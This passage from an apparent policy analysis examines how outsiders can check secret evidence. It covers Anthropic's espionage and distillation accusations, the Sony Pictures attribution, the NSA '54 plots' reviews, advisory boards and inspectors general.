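A month later Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress under oath. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he cited technical evidence from the network the group had used to hide and said the operators took lunch breaks on Chinese time.

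The working hours are weak evidence because Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone, and a criminal or a private contractor may also keep office hours. The holiday limits the suspects to people who follow a Chinese calendar, but it does not show who employed them. The overlap with earlier state hackers could show that, but Anthropic has described this overlap without publishing the evidence for it. The public evidence therefore supports a link to China better than it supports state sponsorship. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

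Anthropic's own wording has varied. It called the group "Chinese state-sponsored" in November 2025, and Graham testified that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, called the campaign only "suspected state-sponsored" and warned that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. The skill of GTG-1002 is therefore a weaker clue to its sponsor.

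Anthropic also had to correct a claim in its web summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it changed this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The mistake greatly exaggerated the speed of the attack, and a reader without the logs could not have worked out the right figure.

By September 2026 Anthropic had begun publishing indicators in some cases. It listed web domains and a network address for a fraudulent dating operation, and it linked a Russian espionage group to one already described publicly by others. Microsoft had reported in July on how that group stole data through hotel wifi. The Russian attribution was easier to check than the one from 2025 because other investigators had seen some of the same activity outside Claude.

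### The copying accusations and the case for export controls

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleged that the three had gained access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

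Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) disclosed more of the evidence behind its claims than the espionage report had. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic had used request metadata to identify particular DeepSeek researchers and had matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's public product plans. Some industry partners had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Publishing them would have shown the accused companies what to hide next time and might have exposed individual employees.

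In the post, Anthropic then used the accusation to argue for US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Critics of these controls point to the rapid progress of Chinese AI as a sign that the controls do not work. Anthropic replied that this progress depended "in significant part" on copying American models. It added that copying on this scale takes advanced chips, and that the attacks therefore strengthened the case for controls.

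This argument also needs evidence of how much the copying improved the Chinese models. Account records can't provide that, even if every account was correctly attributed. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made less than 1% of the exchanges. In September, Anthropic wrote that distillation had produced large gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. If so, even a small share could matter a good deal, but that finding also came from Anthropic, which had made the accusations. The number of exchanges had also grown by then, with Anthropic attributing 151 million between May and July to Alibaba alone.

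Lichtenberg (2026) placed the February accusations in a long-running dispute over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Replies to later accusations addressed both the facts and that dispute. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had used large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that officials had given no justification and that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

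Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. He left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was available before the export controls. That first release came 36 days before K3's, which is long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stages of training. His point is stronger against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5 than against the claim that it used some Fable 5 data.

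On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including the original three, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) called the detail about each company unusually specific. The advisory describes copying as the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. On the intelligence agencies' usual scale, "likely" leaves a 20 to 45% chance that the government did not know.

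The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models and abilities the two companies allegedly copied, but do not explain how the agencies reached these conclusions. Anthropic had been giving technical indicators to the authorities since at least February. If the agencies relied mostly on the AI companies' records, the advisory does not provide the independent check that the February accusations lacked.

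Some of the advisory's details also conflict with public release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates they gave for the copying are wrong. This doesn't clear DeepSeek, but an error this easy to spot is a reason to want the rest of the evidence checked.

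The agencies' and Anthropic's accounts of Moonshot also differ. The agencies alleged that it had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot had sent the vast majority of one batch of nearly 300,000 requests to Opus, a different Claude model. It said the company targeting Fable was Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which gave up because of the safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since Moonshot may have used Fable in other requests, but Anthropic's does not corroborate the agencies' claim.

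China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported this in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. Like its accusers, the ministry had an interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot test a general denial.

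### The Sony Pictures precedent

Sometimes the evidence does come out years later. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its private emails. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It said it had to withhold some evidence to protect sources and methods, but it described three links:

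- The malicious code resembled code that North Korean hackers had written before.
- Internet addresses written into the code had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure.
- The tools resembled those used against South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013.

Two weeks later President Obama signed an order for new sanctions on North Korea.

Several security experts, including Bruce Schneier and Marc Rogers, were not convinced. Hackers reuse each other's code, and anyone could have used some of the computers at those addresses. The first message to Sony asked for money and did not mention the film. The security company Norse suspected a former employee. In January 2015 FBI director James Comey replied that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their real addresses, which only North Koreans used, and that his critics did not have all the facts. The New York Times then reported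 that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks before the attack. If the report was correct, that access would explain why officials were so sure yet said so little.

In September 2018 prosecutors unsealed a 179-page criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. It traced email and social media accounts used to prepare the Sony attack to accounts linked to Park and to a North Korean front company in China. An indictment unsealed in 2021 charged two more men and alleged that all three belonged to North Korean military intelligence. None of them has stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence. But the complaint relied heavily on records that investigators had obtained with search warrants, which prosecutors could publish without revealing what the NSA had seen.

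The FBI was very probably right, but the doubters were reasonable because the evidence they had seen was thin. Better evidence would have helped to settle the sanctions debate, but it arrived almost four years later.

### Eichensehr's standard for public accusations

Kristen Eichensehr, a law professor, argued in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that international law should require a state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the accusation. A UN group of government experts had agreed in 2015 that such accusations "should be substantiated", but the United States, Britain and France deny that they have any legal duty to publish evidence. Eichensehr's rule would not require a government to make its suspicions public, or to prove its case as it would in court.

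Under her standard, foreign governments, security companies and researchers could compare the evidence with what they have seen themselves, so the accuser would not choose who checks it. She thinks this would expose mistakes and make true accusations more believable. It would also help states learn how other states behave online, which they need to know before agreeing on rules. For the same reason, she prefers many separate investigators to a single international body.

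The Sony case gives her some support. The malicious code was available outside the government, and in 2016 a group of security companies led by Novetta, without access to the NSA's secrets, published a study linking it to a series of other attacks since 2009.

One objection to requiring governments to publish evidence when they name an attacker is that even limited evidence teaches attackers what to avoid. An agency may also have only one source and nothing it can safely publish instead. Under a strict rule, it would then have to keep quiet about an attack it knew a foreign state had carried out, and other possible victims might go unwarned. A government could partly solve this by warning potential victims without naming the attacker.

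The rule would be hard to enforce, and a guilty state would deny the accusation whatever the evidence. But the accused state is seldom the audience that matters. Allies deciding whether to join sanctions, or legislators deciding whether to restrict exports, may well change their minds when they see the evidence.

The standard fits AI companies less well. It would bind only states, and it assumes that somebody else has seen part of the attack. Copies of malicious code end up with victims and antivirus companies, but conversations with Claude are mostly on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that would later let others check whether it had altered its records, but not whether it had interpreted them correctly. Cross-checking works better if a cloud provider or a rival lab saw the same accounts and is free to publish its own conclusion, even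 an unwelcome one.

### Witness, victim and advocate

Anthropic was the main witness in both of its cases because it held the records. In the copying case, it was also the victim, and it was asking for limits on the chips available to the competitors it accused. In the espionage case, its safeguards had at first failed to stop the attackers, it sold AI tools for cyber defence, and it campaigned for export controls.

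These interests do not make the evidence false. Anthropic disclosed that its own product had helped hackers break into government agencies, which a company worried only about its reputation might have kept quiet. But the disclosure also served as advertising, as did the later warning about Mythos Preview. Readers cannot tell from the company's motives alone whether it was being candid or promoting itself.

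Graham moved from evidence to advocacy when he told Congress that the Chinese operators "had to use our systems" because American policy had kept advanced chips from China. He argued that relaxing the controls would let China build equally capable models, and that American companies would then not see the attacks coming. President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, so the controls were in dispute at the time.

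Anthropic could tell from its logs that the group used Claude, but not that it had no alternative. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she thought Chinese state hackers could have used private models of their own, and that choosing a closely watched American one suggested they wanted to be seen. Her theory is also speculative, but if she is right, the incident provides little evidence about whether chip controls work.

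On 2 December, less than three weeks after the report, a Democratic and a Republican senator wrote to the National Cyber Director about the claim and urged his office to keep coordinating with Congress (Hassan and Ernst, 2025). No standing outside body could examine the incident, because the government had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. Anthropic chose which partners received its indicators.

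Congress was the only forum the company had not chosen, and members could question Graham under oath. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president responsible for security, testified at the same hearing, so members could also question a competitor. Graham wrote in his statement that Anthropic had taken steps to share its indicators with other frontier labs. A lab that received them could tell a committee whether they matched a group it already knew, and would have no commercial reason to protect Anthropic if they did not.

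## Advisers with security clearances

Members of Congress could question Anthropic's witness about the espionage campaign, but they could not read the company's logs. Cleared advisers, who come from outside the deciding body and receive clearances to review secret material and advise on it, can sometimes see the underlying evidence. In 2013 and 2014, two groups of cleared advisers checked American officials' claims about the success of secret surveillance and published enough to show where the officials were wrong.

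### The claim about 54 plots

In June 2013 the Guardian began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. They exposed two programmes. The NSA used section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls, though not what the callers said. It used section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the contents of foreigners' calls and emails.

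On 18 June the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a House committee that the programmes had provided leads to help prevent "over 50 potential terrorist events". ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traced how officials and members of Congress used the number. The NSA settled on 54 and usually said only that the programmes had "contributed" to its understanding of these cases. But a slide at one of Alexander's talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED", and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee told the House that surveillance had stopped attacks 54 times. When the House voted on whether to end the collection of phone records, one congressman credited that programme alone with all 54.

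In October 2013 Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, got NSA director Keith Alexander to agree that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. Leahy called the claim that the NSA's surveillance programmes had thwarted 54 plots "plainly wrong". But the list stayed secret and the NSA had named only four of the cases, so he could not show the public what the programmes had done in the other 50.

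### Choosing the reviewers

Critics had reason to expect a lenient report from the Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. President Obama chose its five members himself. They were Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief; Michael Morell, who had just retired as deputy director of the CIA; and three law professors, two of whom had worked in the White House.

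The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is harder for a president to pack. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. But the law did not require anyone to fill the seats. The board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, while the NSA was collecting phone records every day. Its chairman took office about a week before the first news story based on Edward Snowden's leaks.

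### How officials grant and withdraw clearances

An American can get a security clearance only if a government agency sponsors her. Investigators check her background, and officials then weigh factors such as her foreign ties, debts, drug use and past handling of secrets. If they refuse or later withdraw the clearance, she can usually see the reasons and appeal within the government. Courts have mostly declined to second-guess these decisions since the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

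This gives the government leverage over anyone who needs a clearance to earn a living. In January 2025 President Trump revoked any clearances still held by Morell and dozens of other former officials who had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia was behind the release of Hunter Biden's emails. In April he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. He also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at the security company SentinelOne, and Krebs resigned within days. Neither man was punished for advice he had given as a cleared reviewer, but future reviewers could conclude that angering the president would put their own clearances and their colleagues' at risk.

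### What the reviewers saw

Officials can usually limit what an adviser reads under the need-to-know rule, but the two groups of 2013 got unusually good access. The NSA gave the Review Group details of all 54 cases. The oversight board received classified briefings from the NSA, CIA, FBI and others, watched a demonstration of the phone-records system, and read secret court opinions. The agencies also answered its members' follow-up questions.

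The agencies had still chosen the 54 cases as successes, which made a negative finding more convincing. If the phone records made little difference in the cases their defenders had picked, they probably made little difference elsewhere. A positive finding about either programme would prove less, because the list left out any cases in which surveillance had failed.

### What the classified cases showed

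Phone records played a part in 12 of the 54 cases. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) sorted these 12 by how the records might have helped. Some fell into more than one category.

| How phone records could help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Confirm or add details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
| Show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
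| Help investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Reveal that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Uncover a plot | 0 |
| Disrupt a plot | 0 |

The board asked in each case whether investigators could have got the same result with a narrower request for records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation.

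The best-known case was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had intercepted emails in which Najibullah Zazi asked an al-Qaeda courier about mixing explosives, and the FBI followed him from Colorado to New York. The phone records added one new telephone number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI had already identified by other means.

The single unknown suspect was a San Diego man, Basaaly Moalin, who had sent $8,500 to a militant group in Somalia. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020, a federal appeals court that had read the classified file wrote that the file did not support any impression officials might have given that phone records were important to the evidence against him.

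The Review Group reached a similar verdict a month before the board. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013) concluded that the phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" and that the government could have obtained them in time with ordinary court orders. In 2012 the NSA searched the database for 288 numbers or other identifiers, and these searches led to 12 tips to the FBI.

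They were much more positive about section 702, which had contributed to all but one of the 54 cases. If both groups worked from the same list, at least 11 of the 12 phone-records cases had also drawn on section 702. Combining the cases into a single figure of 54 had therefore made the weaker phone-records programme look responsible for section 702's successes.

But access to classified information did not stop everyone from accepting the official claim of 54 foiled plots. Members of the House Intelligence Committee kept repeating it after receiving the NSA's breakdown of the cases. Even Clarke and colleagues described the 54 cases as investigations that had prevented terrorist attacks, two months after Alexander admitted that some were not plots. The oversight board did better because it examined the phone-records cases one by one.

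Researchers without clearances came surprisingly close to establishing how often phone records led to terrorism cases. The think tank New America used mostly public records to study 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States since 2001, and found that phone records had helped start at most 1.8% of the cases. It could not rule out a secret success that had never reached a court, because that required reading the classified list.

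The board applied a demanding test. It accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that a tool can be useful without providing the decisive clue. For instance, knowing that a foreign plotter has no American contacts lets investigators look elsewhere. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote separate statements disagreeing with the majority's view that the programme was unlawful and should end. Readers could therefore see that members with the same access to classified information agreed on much of the evidence but disagreed about how much a modest benefit was worth.

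### From secret findings to a public report

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board tested its ideas at a public workshop and hearing, where serving officials could object. It then sent the agencies its draft account of the facts about the programme's effectiveness, without its conclusions, so that they could correct mistakes. The report also went through a classification review, in which officials check for information that is still secret. The board says that none of the resulting changes affected its analysis or recommendations, and that nobody outside the board reviewed the substance.

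The published report gave totals for all 12 cases but described only four, so readers had to trust the board about the other eight. They had some reason to, because the Review Group had come to much the same conclusion. Obama had picked that group separately, and its members included a CIA veteran.

Neither group could order the NSA to stop. The board briefed the White House in December and met Obama two weeks before publishing its report. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, after an appeals court had also ruled it unlawful.

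This would have happened differently without Snowden's 2013 leaks. A board with security clearances could have studied the phone records programme in 2012, but it could not have told the public that the programme existed.

### JASON and the Defense Science Board

Advisory bodies differ in who picks their members and who decides what they publish, and a body can be independent in one respect but not the other.

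| Body | Who chooses the members | Who controls publication | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Its existing members | The agency that ordered the study | The agency may act or do nothing |
| Defense Science Board | The defence secretary | The Pentagon | The Pentagon may act or do nothing |
| UK Independent Reviewer | The Home Secretary | The reviewer, subject to secrecy law; ministers must give the reports to Parliament | Parliament can change the law |
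| Cyber Safety Review Board | Homeland Security officials | Homeland Security | Public criticism, but no penalties |

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics with clearances, who have advised the US government since 1960. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted the group to accept three members that DARPA had chosen. JASON refused and DARPA ended its contract, although another Pentagon office soon took over as sponsor. The group took its independence seriously, but a sponsor could easily punish it for doing so.

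JASON has much less say over who reads its work. In 1966 four of its scientists studied whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and found strong military reasons against it. The public could not read the study until 2003. Secret advice like this may improve a decision, but voters cannot use it to judge the decision while it still matters.

The Defense Science Board has advised the Pentagon since 1956. In 2013 it published a blunt warning that the armed forces were unprepared for a major cyberattack. The public version left out a list of American weapons whose designs hackers had compromised. The Washington Post obtained the list a few months later. Publishing the list would have told the hackers what the Pentagon knew, which is a plausible reason to withhold it. Readers of the public version still learned the main conclusion.

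Defence secretaries of both parties have dismissed all the board's members. Lloyd Austin did so in 2021, along with the members of many other Pentagon panels, and Pete Hegseth did the same in 2025. A mass dismissal reminds members that the secretary can remove them at will, even if it is not a reprisal for a particular report.

### Britain's Independent Reviewer

Britain gives much of this work to one person, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who is usually a senior barrister and works part-time. The Home Secretary, the minister with the most at stake in the reviews, appoints the reviewer. The post has still produced real criticism. In 2015 David Anderson, who held it from 2011 to 2017, called the existing surveillance law intolerable in the long run. He had the highest level of clearance and wrote that officials had withheld nothing he asked to see.

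A year later the government asked him to examine the bulk surveillance powers in a new bill, after the opposition demanded an independent review. He recruited a technical expert, an experienced investigator and a barrister who had worked in closed hearings. Together they studied about 60 cases and, like the American board, asked whether the agencies could have got the same results in other ways.

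In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), David Anderson, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, found a "clear operational purpose" for the intelligence agencies' bulk powers. He was more cautious about bulk hacking because the agencies had not yet used it, so there was no record to test. His main recommendation was a standing panel of cleared academics and industry experts to follow changes in technology, which Parliament wrote into law that autumn. A similar panel would suit AI better than an occasional review by one lawyer, because an AI model can become outdated in months.

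### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to investigate serious cyberattacks. Its members came from government and the security industry, which brought expertise but also conflicts of interest. The deputy chair, a Google executive, stepped aside when the board investigated Microsoft, a Google competitor.

In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published in April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. The board also found that Microsoft had been slow to correct a misleading public statement, made in September 2023, about how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft later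 realized it had no evidence for that explanation, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel testimony or impose fines. Even so, two months after it published its report on Microsoft, the company's president told Congress that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the report cited. Publicity worked because the board could name the company and explain its mistakes in detail. Much of the evidence came from companies rather than spies, so officials had less to remove before publication.

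### The American boards since January 2025

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and the inquiry stopped before the board could report.

The White House also told the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to resign. Defense One (2025) pointed out that the board had helped reveal abuses of section 702 because its members could read the classified data. The removals left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, but the board needs three for a quorum. According to The Record, it could no longer open or close projects, although its staff could continue work that the full board had approved.

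Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled their dismissals void, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. Walton knew the subject well from serving on the secret surveillance court, where in 2009 he restricted the NSA's access to phone records after the agency had broken the court's rules for more than two years.

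The government appealed, and the board did not recover its quorum. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging a court in November to protect the board, but the Supreme Court's decision makes protecting it much harder.

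In April 2026, weeks before section 702 was due to expire, the board's staff published a report that largely praised it and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it became too reluctant to search the data for information about Americans. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) called the report comprehensive and its case for renewal strong. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member who favoured the administration. A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules the full board adopted in October 2024, as Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported.

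The Review Group had also found section 702 valuable in 2013, so the conclusion is not a sign of bias. But in 2014 two members with full access could publish their disagreement with the majority, while in 2026 no other member was left to disagree. Readers therefore could not tell whether the evidence was one-sided or only the report's account of it. The board may soon have no members, because Williams's term has expired and the law lets her stay for only a year longer.

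### Advisers whom AI companies choose

AI companies have recruited their own advisers from the security agencies. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, who had led the NSA until that February, to its board and its safety committee. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a national security advisory council of former senators and senior officials. One member, Jill Hruby, led the National Nuclear Security Administration when it began testing Claude.

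Advisers with security clearances can tell a company's leaders whether a government warning sounds normal, and whom to call if it does not. They may not be able to find out whether the warning is true, because even a former NSA director with a clearance can see only the classified information he has a need to know. Advisers who are briefed may be unable to tell colleagues without clearances why they recommend withdrawing a model.

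OpenAI's safety committee can delay the release of a model, whereas Anthropic's council only advises, and part of its job is to find government uses for the company's products. Both groups answer only to their company, unlike the cleared directors whom the US government requires at some foreign-owned defence contractors. The advisers may well improve their company's decisions, but neither company has promised to publish its advisers' objections, and a customer who loses access to a model has no way to learn what they said.

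### A fusion centre for AI threats

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has proposed a permanent place for companies and intelligence agencies to share classified information. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), she argues that both sides had to improvise the rules during the dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. She expects the next crisis to concern biological weapons, where the threat information is more sensitive and no comparable channel exists.

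Her AI Threat Fusion Center would test models against classified threats. Companies would report suspicious prompts and patterns of behaviour, but not logs that identify users. The agencies would share intelligence to help companies design safeguards. Firewalls would stop officials from using a company's disclosures to punish it, because companies might otherwise prefer to keep quiet.

Hersman says that clearing people from industry is slow and that the pool of cleared staff will remain small and limited to US citizens. That excludes many of the people who build the models. She proposes a core group of cleared experts, one-time access to particular secrets for some others, and less sensitive versions of reports for everyone else.

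In June 2026 a centre like this might have let cleared Anthropic employees read the intelligence behind the government's fear of diversion. But it would do little for the public, because government and companies would run it together and both have reasons to keep their mistakes private. Hersman's plan calls for civil liberties protections and codified oversight, but it does not include an outside reviewer or require public reports.

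### Research centres as testers

The NSA helps set the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 and also decides which models reach the threshold. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes separating these jobs by having federally funded research and development centres do the testing. These centres are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

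A developer would give one of these centres access to its model. Staff would run the classified tests on an isolated network, keep full records, and report for each standard whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell below it, or gave an inconclusive result. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The memo estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million for 15 to 30 evaluations, or $1 million to $5 million each.

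This plan partly solves the staffing problem, because the centres already have cleared experts and secure computers. It also keeps the testers independent of AI companies, which could not fund them. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four centres that the memo suggests. A centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract, much as JASON might have after 2002. The Federation of American Scientists memo concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but argues that they would still be better than an agency assessing its own work.

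The centres' reports would be classified, so the public would see no more than it does now unless the government agreed to release something. The government could start by publishing how many models the centres had tested and how often the NSA's director had overruled them. The oversight board did something similar in its phone-records review, publishing how many cases it had examined and how often the records had helped, without describing most of the cases.

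## Inspectors general and the staff who report to them

An inspector general is an official inside a government body who has legal powers to investigate it and a duty to report to the legislature. Inspectors general can demand files, whereas cleared advisers usually read only what officials agree to show them. The best evidence that this power matters comes from the US Justice Department, where auditors compared secret surveillance applications with the documents meant to support them.

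### What the Inspector General Act allows

Congress created many inspector general posts in the Inspector General Act of 1978. In the large departments, the president nominates the inspector general and the Senate confirms the nominee. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) explains that inspectors general can hire their own staff. Their investigators therefore do not owe their jobs to the officials they investigate.

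Suppose the Commerce Department's inspector general wanted to know what evidence lay behind the June 2026 letter that took Anthropic's models offline. The inquiry would go roughly like this:

1. She opens it herself. The commerce secretary has general supervision over her, but under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 4* he may not stop her from starting or finishing an investigation.
2. She asks for Commerce's records. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* gives her access to all of them, whatever other laws provide, unless Congress has expressly limited the access of inspectors general. Her staff still need clearances to read classified files.
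3. She can subpoena documents from Amazon or Anthropic, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. She cannot subpoena the NSA. She can only ask it for help, which it must give "insofar as is practicable" and where its own rules allow.
4. If officials refuse her unreasonably, she reports this to the commerce secretary.
5. She reports to the secretary twice a year, and he has 30 days to send the report to Congress with any comments. For a particularly serious problem he has seven days.
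6. She posts her recommendations online within three days of giving him the final version, without anything that the law forbids her to disclose.
7. He has six months to decide what to do about each recommendation and a year from the report to finish doing it. If he misses that second deadline, she tells Congress.

It is odd that she could force a private company to hand over its records but could only request another agency's. She also can't order the secretary to withdraw the letter. Her influence depends on whether Congress and the public care about what she finds.

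### When a department head can stop an inquiry

Some departments have exceptions for secret work. The defence secretary may stop an inquiry by the department's inspector general if the secretary judges this necessary to protect national security and the inquiry requires access to operational plans, intelligence, certain criminal investigations, or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell the responsible committees of Congress, and the secretary must give the committees reasons for the decision.

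The attorney general, the secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security, and the directors of national intelligence and the CIA have similar powers. The attorney general can also withhold grand jury evidence from other departments' inspectors general, for instance if releasing it would seriously threaten national security.

The commerce secretary could not lawfully block an inspector general's inquiry into the Anthropic letter on security grounds. But the defence secretary could probably stop the Defense Department's inspector general from examining the NSA's work on the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409, because the NSA is part of that department.

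### The route for an "urgent concern"

Intelligence employees and contractors can start an inquiry themselves under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The Act covers an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress about such an activity. It does not cover disagreements about policy.

An employee takes a complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

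In 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress because Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it did not meet the legal definition of urgent. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed without revealing its contents, and the government released it within weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. After the dispute, Congress gave inspectors general the sole authority to decide whether a complaint is urgent.

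### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI got permission from the secret surveillance court to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's election campaign. The court renewed the permission three times. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reviewed all four applications and published his report in December 2019. His staff read more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 people. They found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, as Lucas reported for NPR.

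One of the worst errors concerned Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports on Trump and Russia the FBI had used. According to DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), a later report by Horowitz's office, the applications exaggerated how much of Steele's past information the FBI had corroborated. FBI rules required the agent who dealt with Steele to approve this description, but nobody showed it to him, and he told investigators he would not have approved it. The FBI kept relying on Steele's claims in its renewals even after his main source had contradicted several of them. An FBI lawyer also altered an email so that it denied Page's past relationship with another agency, and he later pleaded guilty.

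Horowitz also concluded that the FBI was entitled to open its investigation and found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias influenced that decision. The Justice Department then conceded that the last two of the four surveillance orders lacked a sufficient basis. Page sued and lost in the lower courts, but in 2026 the department reportedly agreed to pay him $1.25 million, according to Executive Functions.

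### The audit of 29 other applications

Horowitz then wanted to know whether the Page case was an exception. Since 2001 the FBI has required its agents to keep a "Woods file" of documents supporting every factual claim in each application. It adopted the rule after the surveillance court complained about errors in 75 applications.

The FBI made 3,399 applications to monitor Americans and permanent residents in the five years to September 2019. The auditors visited eight field offices and picked 29 applications. Those offices had more than 700 in total, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020). The auditors compared the claims in each of the 29 applications with its Woods file. They did not look for evidence elsewhere, search for important facts that an agent had left out, or judge how much a mistake mattered.

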